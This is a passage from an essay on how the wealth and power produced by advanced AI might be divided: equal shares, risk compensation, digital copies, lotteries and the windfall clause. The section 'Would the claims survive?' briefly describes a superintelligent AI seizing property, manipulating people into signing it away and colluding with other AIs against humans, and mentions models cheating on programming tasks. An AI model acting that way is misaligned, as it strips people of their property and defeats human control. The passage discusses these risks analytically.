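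A 5% stake in a company, shared equally, would pay each person too little to live on. If the company made $1 trillion in annual profit and paid all of it to shareholders, the stake would earn $50 billion a year. That is about $150 for each American, or $6 for each person in the world. If the government held the stake, it could spend the dividends on other things, such as aircraft carriers, so citizens would have an equal share only if they had a right to them.

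*AI 2040*, the future that AI Futures Project recommends, has a far larger dividend. According to Astral Codex Ten, American citizens in the scenario get $25,000 each in 2033 and $1.6 million each in 2035, adjusted for a collapse in the price of most goods. The payment rises with computing power production, and the state can afford it because AI makes the economy grow by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages each year. The scenario assumes both this growth and an American government that makes only good decisions.

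### Claims on sunlight and galaxies

Proposals for the more distant future divide the physical resources themselves. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a scheme in which each person owns one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Each share is about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, or roughly 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today.

Nobody could use that much at home, so people would rent out their entitlements. Anyone may collect sunlight in space up to their own entitlement. A company that collects more must rent the difference from other people, who each set a price for their slice in a public database. The state matches the company with the cheapest slice still available and bills the company, for example $283 payable within 30 days. Cheating would be difficult because solar panels are hard to hide.

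The scheme's author admits that it might do more harm than good if governments adopted it soon, since a legal obstacle could delay the first companies that try to collect sunlight in space. Rents would also be close to zero at first. If companies used 1% of the sunlight, 99% of slices would have no tenant, and their owners would undercut one another. By Dworkin's measure, a rent near zero is the right price, because a company that takes sunlight nobody else wants deprives no one of anything. But an equal claim on the Sun would then give people too little to live on in the years when many of them might first lose their wages.

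Some people already plan to own more than an equal share of space. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, said he was saving money to buy entire galaxies (Landymore, 2026, *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*). In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everybody starts with a claim on space. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach and 8 billion people divide them equally, each person gets two and a half.

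*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes a plan that would let owners sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period, so people who were rich before advanced AI could end up with far more than others. One option in the plan is to release resources in stages, with 10% now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. The plan would also reserve 10% for people who behaved altruistically. According to the critique, this reward probably would not work, because people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich first instead of hoping for a prize, and those who want the prize have a reason to appear altruistic rather than actually help others. This objection seems justified, especially if the judges have to compare the deeds of billions of people.

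Someone would also have to enforce these claims across vast distances. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and their inhabitants might then choose not to intervene. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement on space that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI guard. The guard would stay more powerful than the colonists and stop them from seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

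These guards would be the most powerful police force in history, and a flaw in their design could affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only this narrow code. Claims on the Sun are much easier to police, since light from the Sun reaches even Neptune in about four hours.

### Does bearing the risk earn an equal share?

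Bostrom and colleagues argue that people who did not contribute to AI as builders or investors should still share in its benefits, because they bear part of the risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would die along with everyone else if a superintelligent system destroyed humanity, yet nobody asked for her consent to that risk. Fairness therefore requires that she receive a "commensurate portion" of the benefits if things go well, since nobody would be left to compensate if they went badly.

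They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, particularly when victims could not collect damages after the harm. They caution that charging inventors for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to strangers, can be worse than charging them nothing.

The argument strongly supports giving the girl something, but it gives much weaker support for making her share equal to everyone else's. For example, before anyone builds the AI, Ana has 1 near unit and Ben has 1 far unit, so each has a satisfaction of 1. The project has a 10% chance of killing them both, leaving each with a satisfaction of 0, and a 90% chance of making all 100 units available. Ana would accept the gamble if she got about 1.23 near units in the good outcome, because 0.9 × √1.23 is about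 1. Ben would accept it for about 1.11 units. The developer could compensate both of them fully and keep more than 97 units.

Compensation would also differ from person to person. Ana needs more than Ben because extra units do less for her. A child has more years to lose than a 90-year-old. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure may welcome the gamble and need no compensation. Poor people often accept danger for less money than rich people do. If the payment depended on how much money people would accept for the risk, a banker in Zurich would probably get more than the girl in Azerbaijan, which few people who find her case persuasive would want.

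No share of the wealth, however large, can compensate some people for the risk of death the project imposes on them. If Cara already holds the 80 units she needs, her satisfaction is 1 and cannot rise. A 10% risk of death therefore lowers her average satisfaction to 0.9, whatever she gets in return. Anyone whose wants are satiable and already satisfied has the same good complaint against the project.

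One could instead treat the girl as a partner in the venture. Everyone risks one life, so everyone gets an equal return. This comes closer to equal shares, but investors have also risked their money, and engineers have put in years of work. Partnership would give everyone the same return for risking their life, without settling how much of the total should go to investors and engineers for their money and work.

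Bostrom and colleagues give two other reasons for sharing widely: nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, and most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. Most people would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance to share some of the winnings, as insurance against losing. Ben, who values every extra dollar equally, would gain nothing from this insurance, and a company that felt sure of winning would refuse it.

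Their other argument is that generosity would take only a small share of a much larger economy. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes only about six doublings, 5% of it could pay every person alive $40,000 a year and provide excellent health care. The other 95% could still belong to a handful of people, so the case for an equal payment out of part of the gains is much stronger than the case for dividing all of the gains equally.

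### Citizens and foreigners

An American fund that paid only American citizens would give the girl in Azerbaijan nothing. *AI 2040* does include foreigners. Webull reports that the scenario's US government pays an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults abroad, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The payments exclude China because it has its own AI boom. The first payments would total $4.8 trillion a year, far more than any country has given in aid. But if the 2035 figures for Americans and foreigners use the same adjusted dollars, an American would get 160 times as much as a foreigner.

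A state may owe its own citizens more than it owes other people, which is a plausible reason to spend tax revenue mainly at home but a poor reason to claim the solar system, which no country made. Governments may still claim it. In November 2026, President Trump declared space a frontier for all humanity and asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). Forethought worries that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system.

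Equal claims for all of humanity would need an international agreement before anyone had such a lead, because afterwards the leader would have to give up something it already held.

### People who do not exist yet

The argument that people should receive a share as compensation for risk does not obviously cover future people. Bostrom and colleagues include "at least" everyone alive at the time of the dangerous transition, and it is doubtful that a disaster harms someone it prevents from ever existing. Yet future people could vastly outnumber the living. If 8 billion people divided all the wealth among themselves and the population later grew to 8 trillion, only 0.1% of those people would have received a share. Everyone else would depend on inheritance, gifts or wages.

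Critics object that giving equal shares to the living would make people alive today oligarchs over later generations and might make present-day values permanent. It would also give movements an odd incentive to convert people or have more children before the division, so as to gain a larger part of the future.

The other ways of dividing the future's resources have serious faults too. If resources went to whoever controlled the most AI, developers would have a reason to spend less on safety and more on gaining control. The outcome would also be terrible if the winners had terrible aims. A trustworthy AI could instead use the resources wherever they did the most good, without favoring people alive today, but those people might never agree to it.

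Another option is to reward people in proportion to the good they did beforehand. This can tempt people to take dangerous risks, even though it is meant to create the best incentives. Suppose a researcher can lead a project with a 10% chance of saving the world or step aside for a rival with a 15% chance, and everyone dies if the attempt fails. Failure can't be punished because no one survives it, so a selfish researcher who wants the reward will lead the project despite its lower chance of success.

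Defenders of equal shares reply that the living are entitled to pursue their own aims. They say those who care about distant generations can provide for them out of their own shares, but should not force others to do the same. One objection is that people who did not know whether they would live early or late would never agree to let the early ones take everything. Defenders reject this thought experiment on the grounds that people alive now know when they live and have no reason to think as if they didn't.

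This refusal is consistent, but an egalitarian can't easily make it. A shareholder in an AI company also knows which side of the line they are on, and could refuse on the same ground to share with anyone who owns no stock. Someone who thinks that being lucky enough to own the right shares doesn't entitle a person to the future needs a further reason to think that being born early does.

Releasing resources in stages is a reasonable compromise, since people alive now would then divide only the first part. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. People could correct mistakes between rounds. But the first owners could use their resources to improve their own abilities and then win the later rounds too, so the later rules would have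 to adjust for that advantage.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Digital minds might also have claims to a share. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution that current human norms will not always suit a society that includes digital minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats it as fairly uncontroversial that such minds could have moral status at least equal to a human's. It also discusses the disputed possibility of "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than ours because of their higher moral status.

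Even if every digital mind counts as one person, someone could collect more than an equal share by copying themselves. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a digital person who runs a million copies, collects a share of sunlight for each, and then archives all but one. With 9 billion copies, that person would hold half of the Sun's output.

Copying would affect Ana only after a while if the division went through an equal-income market. With one Ben, she buys all 10 near units and he buys the 90 far ones. If Ben makes copies and each has a full budget, they first bid against one another for far units. Ana keeps her 10 near units until there are nine Bens in total, and then near and far units cost the same. Any further Bens push up the price of both:

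| Number of Bens | Ana's near units | Units for each Ben | Units for all Bens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 19 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

The obvious remedy is to split a claim between the original and the copies. If Ben makes 98 copies, each of the 99 Bens gets 1/99 of a budget. Together they bid what one Ben would have bid, so Ana keeps her 10 near units and copying no longer brings in extra resources. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly suggests, in a reply to a comment, counting clones as parts of one entity.

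Splitting one share among a person's copies protects everyone except the copies. The last Ben did not choose to exist and may be as capable of suffering as the first, yet he has only about 1% of an ordinary share. A rule could require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough for it to live on, which would limit people to as many copies as their own share could support.

Deciding which minds count as copies is also hard. A digital person could train a new mind with different memories and the same aims, then claim a full share for it. If the splitting rule applied to every mind that someone creates, it would apply to human children too, and a child with five siblings would inherit much less than an only child. But if children get full shares, people will try to pass off copies as children. The most promising test is probably whether the creator controls the new mind. Parents can't dictate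 how their grown children will spend or vote, but someone who designs a mind may be able to. A society has good reason to refuse a second share to anyone who would in effect control both shares.

### Would the claims survive?

These schemes are worthless if nobody honours the claims, and *On owning galaxies* predicts that nobody will. Property depends on force, and a superintelligent AI would have more force than any government. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. A chief executive whose AI was loyal only to them would not resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss them. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away, and several AIs might agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. An AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when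 it took over.

Replying in the comments, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten agreed that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. But developers currently try to make AI follow a written specification, which tells it to help its users and obey the law. If that still worked for superintelligent AI, he argued, today's institutions could carry over into the new economy. Officials and AI companies are rich and would want to keep the present order, and no one would have much time to replace it. A chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government.

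Other commenters were unconvinced. One argued that models which cheat on programming tasks have not really absorbed their specifications, so there is little reason to expect a much more powerful system to follow its own. Another pointed out that a company might turn its AI against the rest of the world even if its chief executive couldn't turn it against the company.

Alexander only needs to show that property might survive, not that it probably will, and he does. If people lose control of AI, no rule of division will help them, so it makes sense to plan for the cases in which they keep control. The point about a caring AI is the hardest for him to answer. Such an AI might well ignore Aschenbrenner's savings, but it would have less reason to object to equal shares, since they do not depend on who was rich when it arrived.

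## Lotteries: giving claimants equal chances

When a good would be useless if divided, a lottery can give claimants equal chances instead of equal shares. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, for example, most people would toss a coin for it. Some of the gains from AI may be indivisible in the same way, such as the first doses of a scarce new medicine. But the losers of a lottery get nothing, so anyone who defends lotteries has to explain how the losers benefited from having had a chance.

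### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Nora and Omar, each of whom will die without it. They have waited equally long and would benefit equally. The doctor can give the kidney to Nora or toss a coin. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, giving Nora the kidney produces a total of 1. The coin gives each patient an expected 0.5, which also adds up to 1. A planner who cares only about total expected welfare should be indifferent, yet the coin seems fairer.

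Diamond (1967) raised this objection against the economist John Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In 1955 Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from three assumptions: individuals rank gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average that Ana, Ben and Cara use; society also ranks gambles by expected utility; and social welfare rises when individuals' expected utilities rise. Diamond accepted the expected-utility rule for individuals but not for society.

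Preferring the coin toss violates State Dominance, the principle that one option is at least as good overall as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. This principle follows from Harsanyi's assumption about society.

| Option | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Nora gets the kidney | Omar gets the kidney |
| Give the kidney to Nora | Nora gets the kidney | Nora gets the kidney |

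On heads, the two options have the same result. On tails, they differ only in which of two equally deserving patients survives, so neither result is better. State Dominance therefore makes the options equally good. Many egalitarians are committed to the same conclusion as Harsanyi. Stefánsson points out in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* that the usual ex post theories score each final distribution of welfare and then average the scores. These theories may give extra weight to the worst off, but one patient lives and one dies either way, so both options get the same score.

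Someone who prefers the coin must either give up State Dominance or find a difference between the outcomes that the table leaves out. The philosopher John Broome does the second. On his view, if the doctor gives Nora the kidney without a toss, Omar dies and has also been treated unfairly, which is worse than dying after a fair toss. Because anyone could rescue any principle by adding details to the outcomes, Broome allows two outcomes to count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Stefánsson considers this one reasonable way to set up the problem, but would rather keep facts about risk out of the description of outcomes.

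Stefánsson also has an argument against State Dominance that does not depend on fairness. Imagine a gambler who likes risk and a worrier who hates it. A planner can give the gambler an even chance of a welfare level of 30 or 70 and the worrier a certain 50, or can swap the two. However the gamble turns out, both arrangements produce the same pair of welfare levels, with the people switched. An impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must therefore be indifferent between the arrangements, even though both people prefer the first.

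This is a better reason to doubt State Dominance than the kidney case, because no one gains anything from ignoring the two people's wishes. But it needs a welfare scale that allows comparisons between people and isn't derived from their choices between gambles. Stefánsson argues that such scales are possible, but economists who follow Robbins would reject the comparisons.

### Broome on claims and chances

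Broome's account of fairness explains why a lottery might be fair without being ideal. For Broome, a claim is a duty owed to the person who would receive the good. Omar's need gives him a claim to the kidney. His recovery would also please his employer, which is a reason to treat him but gives him no claim. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

The requirement is purely comparative, so it would be perfectly fair to throw the kidney away and give Nora and Omar nothing. Piller describes this strange result in *Treating Broome Fairly*, and Broome accepts it. Fairness is only one consideration, and people also ought to satisfy claims and do good, so a doctor who wasted the kidney would be acting fairly but wrongly. Tossing a coin is the next fairest option, because it gives both patients the same chance but saves only one. A lottery is right when the benefit of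 using the good outweighs the unfairness that remains.

Claimants sometimes prefer getting nothing to entering a lottery that a rival might win. Piller describes children who would rather stay at home on Sunday than risk seeing a sibling's choice of outing win, and two rival states that would rather neither got a prestigious project than draw lots for it.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, think that waste is itself unfair. In their example, Romeo owes $20 to Abram and $60 to Benvolio but has only $40. Paying them $10 and $30 is proportional to the debts. So is paying them $5 and $15 and keeping the rest, which Broome's formula counts as equally fair. Wintein and Heilmann also require that debts of this kind be satisfied as far as possible, and they give this requirement priority over proportionality. Their version is closer to what most people mean by fairness,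 since Abram could reasonably call it unfair if Romeo kept $20 that he owed.

Broome describes an equal chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and philosophers disagree about what he means. Peter Stone and Tim Henning take him to mean that a chance substitutes for the good itself, as if a 50% chance of a kidney gave Omar half a kidney, and they reject that idea. Piller replies that they have misread Broome, because the coin toss partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment, not Omar's claim. Broome invited the confusion by writing that the argument works only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of a person's claim. Piller's version is easier to defend, because once Omar has lost the toss, his chance is worth nothing to him. It also makes the case for lotteries more modest, since the loser receives only equal treatment.

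When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. Brad Hooker objected with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more, he saw no reason to run even a 1 in 1,000 risk of saving the finger instead. Broome has a good case when claims are almost equal. If two equally hungry people have equal claims to some food, each should have a 50% chance of getting it. If one then becomes very slightly less hungry, it is hard to believe that person should have no chance at all. Piller reconciles the two views by arguing that Broome's theory favours a weighted lottery only when the claims are close in strength. If they are far apart, a win for the weaker claim would be so unfair that it is fairer not to hold a lottery. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate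 the weights, though, so a weighted lottery would give officials a lot of discretion.

### Whose attitude to risk justifies the coin?

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, work out what a planner and the claimants have to think about risk and inequality for a lottery to be better than a direct gift. They assume that the planner prefers any option that gives everyone a better prospect. Suppose the prize is now $100, which can go to Nora or Omar. The answer depends on two amounts:

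- The certainty equivalent is the sum that would be exactly as good for each claimant, if they received it for certain, as an even chance of $100.
- The equality equivalent is the sum that the planner could give to both claimants and regard as exactly as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other.

The lottery is better if the certainty equivalent is higher than the equality equivalent, that is, if the planner dislikes inequality more than the claimants dislike risk.

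| Claimants | Planner | Certainty equivalent | Equality equivalent | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | Dislikes inequality | $50 | $40 | Lottery |
| Dislike risk | Neutral about inequality | $30 | $50 | Direct gift |
| Get satisfaction equal to the square root of their money | Adds up satisfaction | $25 | $25 | Neither |

In the top row, each claimant values the coin flip as much as a certain $50, while the planner thinks the direct gift is only as good as $40 each. The bottom row is Harsanyi's case, where the planner dislikes inequality in money only as much as the claimants dislike risk, so the two effects cancel exactly.

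Some philosophers replace expected utility with rank-dependent theories, in which cautious people give good outcomes less weight than their probability. This makes lotteries harder to justify. If Nora and Omar weight a probability by squaring it, a half chance of the kidney is worth a quarter as much to each of them as the kidney itself. Their two chances together are worth half as much as the kidney, so a planner who wanted the largest total would give it to one of them without a lottery. A planner who strongly disliked inequality could still prefer to flip a coin, but Bradley and Stefánsson see no independent reason why that dislike should always be strong enough. They also consider people who overweight small chances and underweight large ones, as many do in experiments. A planner might then use a lottery for three patients but not for two, which is a peculiar view of fairness.

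Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory called chance-sensitive utility, in which a chance of a good is itself a good and can have diminishing returns. Going from no chance to a 50% chance may be worth more than going from 50% to certainty. Suppose a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 60% as much as a kidney. Giving two patients a 50% chance each is then worth 1.2 kidneys, so even a planner who only adds up benefits would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to one of them. A planner who cares about equality has a further reason to spread the chances evenly.

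They cite people's usual preference for known odds over unknown ones as support for diminishing returns. Someone who values chances this way would rather have a known 50% chance than a bet that is equally likely to give them no chance or a certain win, because the known chance is worth 0.6 to them and the bet is worth 0.5 on average.

But the theory has to explain why tossing the coin is fair even to an unconscious patient who never feels hope. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a chance is good for people whether or not they want it. Welfarists who measure welfare by people's preferences can't accept this, and an unconscious patient who dies probably gained nothing from the toss. Equal treatment seems to better explain why the doctor should toss the coin.

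The theory also implies that equal odds are not always best. A chance may do more good for a bold person than for an anxious one, so a planner who wanted to do the most good overall would sometimes give bold people better odds. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that planners seldom know enough to do this, and that the policy would encourage people to become less cautious. These are good practical reasons to keep the odds equal, even though, on this theory, an equal chance can be worth more to one claimant than to another.

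### What to tell the loser

After the coin toss, Omar is dying and Nora is not. As the philosopher David Wasserman remarked, one cannot eat chances. This complaint about the outcome of the draw is called the ex post complaint. Contractualists judge a policy by the strongest complaint that any individual could make against it, but they disagree about whether ex post complaints count. Some consider people's prospects before the draw, when Omar has no complaint, while others consider how people end up, which gives him an extremely strong one.

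In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann takes a position between the two. Whoever runs a lottery owes the losers a reason to accept the result, and the best reason is that the odds were fair and the loser could easily have won. Equal odds alone don't guarantee that the loser could easily have won. For example, Dutch universities used to allocate places on popular courses by lottery. If two 50-year-olds now needed the same scarce good, an official could give it to whichever of them had the lower lottery number as a student. If everybody had forgotten the numbers, each person would have an even chance as far as anyone could tell. But a different number might have sent the loser to another city, with different friends and a different career, and made them someone they would now barely recognise. With a fresh coin toss, the loser could have won without anything else about them being different.

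Choosing by whether a person was conceived on an even or an odd date would be worse still. Conception on another day would have involved a different sperm and almost certainly produced somebody else, so the loser could never have won.

These cases are artificial, and a loser with nothing to eat may not care which kind of draw it was, but they help us judge whether the builders of AI can defend what they keep as winnings from a fair draw. The builders can't, because uncertainty about who will win does not give everybody an equal chance. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, but the girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could not easily have won that race.

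Even a perfectly fair lottery gives the loser only a reason to accept the result. That may be enough for a student who has to study in Groningen instead of Amsterdam, but it is much less adequate for someone who will be poor for life beside neighbours who won a galaxy.

### An experiment on changing one's mind

People's judgements of fairness can change between the draw and the result. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) studied this in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, with 702 subjects at a laboratory in San Diego. Each task involved two poor Kenyan families, and subjects had no reason to favour either. There were 20 lottery tickets, and the family with the winning ticket would receive $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already assigned 10 tickets, and the subject assigned the other 10.

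Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to family A. A subject who wants equal chances gives all 10 remaining tickets to family B. The experimenters then reveal that the winning ticket is one of the subject's, though not which one, so family A's tickets can no longer win. They unexpectedly offer the subject a chance to reassign the 10 tickets. Many subjects now split them five and five, which looks fair at that moment, but gives family A a 75% chance over the whole procedure, 50% through the computer's tickets and 25% through the subject's.

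In one group of 71 subjects, 78.9% changed at least one decision, and the group changed 68.3% of the decisions it could. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern, seen in 44.3% of cases, was to equalise the families' overall chances at first and later switch to an even split of the live tickets. Subjects equalised the overall chances and stuck to that decision in only 17.2% of cases.

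The subjects might have been giving in to a temptation they would rather have resisted. To find out, the experimenters let 72 subjects give up the right to revise. Subjects chose to commit 40.6% of the time, chose to stay flexible 30.2% of the time and otherwise didn't mind. This is weak evidence that many wanted protection from their own second thoughts, because the subjects who had switched at both earlier opportunities chose commitment only 17% of the time and flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never revised anything chose commitment most often, perhaps to avoid answering twice.

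Another 46 subjects wrote instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. Of these instructions, 57% split those tickets evenly, and only 16% kept the families' overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people follow a simple rule of equalising whatever is still undecided when they choose. The subjects' preferences were also fairly strong. In a further test, subjects could add $5 to the $10 prize by giving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, and they refused 47% of the time.

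The economist Mark Machina had described the opposite attitude in a story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses points out that if she liked tossing the coin before, she should like tossing it again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance". Lotteries depend on people accepting the result as she does, and only a minority in this experiment did.

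The stakes were small, and the subjects had nothing to gain for themselves. Voters deciding whether to tax the winners of a lottery for AI wealth would have much more at stake, and most of them would have lost the draw. They might well approve an equal draw and later vote to share out the prizes. This would suit people who never wanted to gamble, but it would ruin the lottery for Cara, whose project needs 80 units and would be worth nothing if voters took back even one. A lottery for large prizes would therefore need strong protection against a second vote, but that protection would also prevent anyone from correcting a draw that turned out badly.

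### Which gains from AI would need a lottery?

Spiekermann lists three conditions for using a lottery. Splitting the good must be impossible or very harmful, there must be more claims than units of the good, and fairness must matter more than any competing reason. Most AI wealth fails the first condition, because people can divide money, shares and sunlight as finely as they like, and there are more galaxies within reach than people alive. But a good can also be indivisible because of what a claimant wants. An equal split of 100 units is worth nothing to Cara, while a coin toss for all 100 gives her an even chance of finishing her project.

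Early access is the clearest case for a lottery. Bostrom and colleagues think medicine might free people from ageing not long after superintelligent AI arrives. Suppose the first year's supply of such a treatment is enough for 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. Dividing it equally would help no one, because a hundredth of a dose does nothing. A lottery would give everyone a 1% chance of a full dose. But people's claims to the treatment would rarely be equal, because many 95-year-olds would die before the next year's supply arrived, while most 25-year-olds could wait for it.

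Stefánsson would go further and, other things being equal, favour people in greater danger of dying even when treatment would improve everyone's odds by the same amount. Combined with an assumption about how to add up small benefits, this principle favours rescuing one trapped miner over safety measures that raise the survival chance of each of 100 others from 98% to 98.98%, although each option saves 0.98 lives on average. A sensible scheme would probably treat the people in most danger first and draw lots among those in similar danger. The lottery could end once production caught up with demand.

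The case for a lottery is weaker when the claimants want a unique site. Believers who would accept no substitute for Jerusalem can still share it by taking turns or agreeing on rights of access. People also live there already, and their claims are stronger than those of a stranger who wins a lottery. A lottery makes more sense for places that nobody has settled, such as the planets of the nearest star. Even there, the site could end up with somebody who hardly wants it, unless the winner can sell.

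Control over the future may be the least divisible gain from transformative AI. In some scenarios that Bostrom and colleagues consider, whoever first builds superintelligent AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and could determine everything that happens afterwards. This power is decisive only while nobody else has it, so in a sense it meets the condition of indivisibility better than a kidney does. A lottery for it would give each of the world's 8 billion people an equal chance of controlling the future.

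Hardly anyone should want a lottery ticket for control of everyone's lives. Bostrom and colleagues argue that power has rapidly diminishing returns, so most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten. Both options give power over one life on average. But if the value of power is the square root of the number of lives controlled, the certain option is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.32. A 1 in 8 billion chance of controlling 8 billion lives also averages one life but is worth only about 0.00001. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that power should stay spread at least widely enough for people to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for instance through inalienable rights.

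A lottery for control is still worse than the comparison suggests. If Omar loses the toss for the kidney, he is no worse off than if the kidney had never existed. The losers in a lottery for control would be worse off than before, because the winner would gain power over them. The people who would gladly enter either value power linearly or have plans that require the whole world, and they are the people everyone else has most reason to fear as winners.

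Bostrom and colleagues allow that the world might need someone with a decisive advantage to prevent a catastrophe, such as the spread of a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. Even then, choosing that person at random would be reckless, since some candidates would be far more competent and trustworthy than others. Without such an emergency, people could also agree that nobody should have this kind of control. On Broome's theory, withholding a good from everyone is perfectly fair, and the usual objection that this wastes something valuable is weak when the good is power over other people.

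## The windfall clause: pledging extreme AI profits in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms sign a binding contract to share extreme profits before they earn them. A firm that signed would owe almost nothing unless its profits became enormous, and would then have to donate part of them every year for the benefit of humanity as a whole. A firm might agree to this while such profits are only a remote possibility, but once it earns a trillion dollars a year, it has little reason to give much of that away.

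The clause determines how much money leaves the firm, but someone still has to decide who receives it and in what form. This makes it an incomplete rule for dividing wealth, unlike equal shares or a lottery.

### How much a firm would owe

The clause works like an income tax with brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. Each rate applies only to the pre-tax profits within its bracket. The brackets are fractions of gross world product, so they rise as the world economy grows. The dollar figures assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

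| Profits as a share of gross world product | Profits in today's economy | Rate | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $2.17 trillion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | No upper limit |

The main example is set in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars and one firm makes $5 trillion in profit. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It owes $488 billion in total, slightly less than 10% of its profit.

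Today's companies would owe very little. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, reached the second bracket. The most profitable technology companies now earn well over $100 billion a year, so some may have reached that bracket too, but a firm with profits of $150 billion would owe only $300 million. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technological risks, even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% threshold. The leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are much further from it.

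The small payments in the second bracket are meant to give the people who distribute the money some practice while little is at stake. A firm that had paid for several years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding.

### Why early promises are cheap

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what the pledge would have cost a firm in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that the firm would owe $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Investors value distant money less than money today, so the calculation reduces each payment by 10% for every year of delay. If the payments were certain, they would be worth about $65 billion in total. At a 1% chance, the estimated cost is $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year.

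In return, the firm might win goodwill from customers, attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and reduce the risk that a government seizes its assets. The mining company Union Minière tried something similar after making huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried that the government would nationalise it, the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

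The cost of the pledge rises quickly as windfall profits become more likely. If a firm saw a 10% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the pledge would cost it about $170 billion, roughly 260 times as much. That is about a sixth of Anthropic's value earlier in 2026, when investors put it at close to $1 trillion (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026). O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was running out, and a leading AI firm can probably no longer sign for the price of ordinary corporate charity.

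The legal case depends on signing early too. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest. Courts there allow reasonable donations, and they have used the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. Payments under the clause could far exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider the pledge's expected cost when the firm signed it, not what the firm ended up paying.

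"The Windfall Clause" compares the clause to stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. A shareholder who objected to a windfall clause would probably have to sue within three years of its signing, long before any large payment was due.

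This argument is convincing for a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall, but much less so for one whose directors expect a windfall. OpenAI and Anthropic may have more freedom than most firms, because both are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit. The law also differs between countries. Chinese company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, though courts can't enforce that provision. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds several differences between English and Delaware law that could make a clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom.

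### Who decides what recipients get

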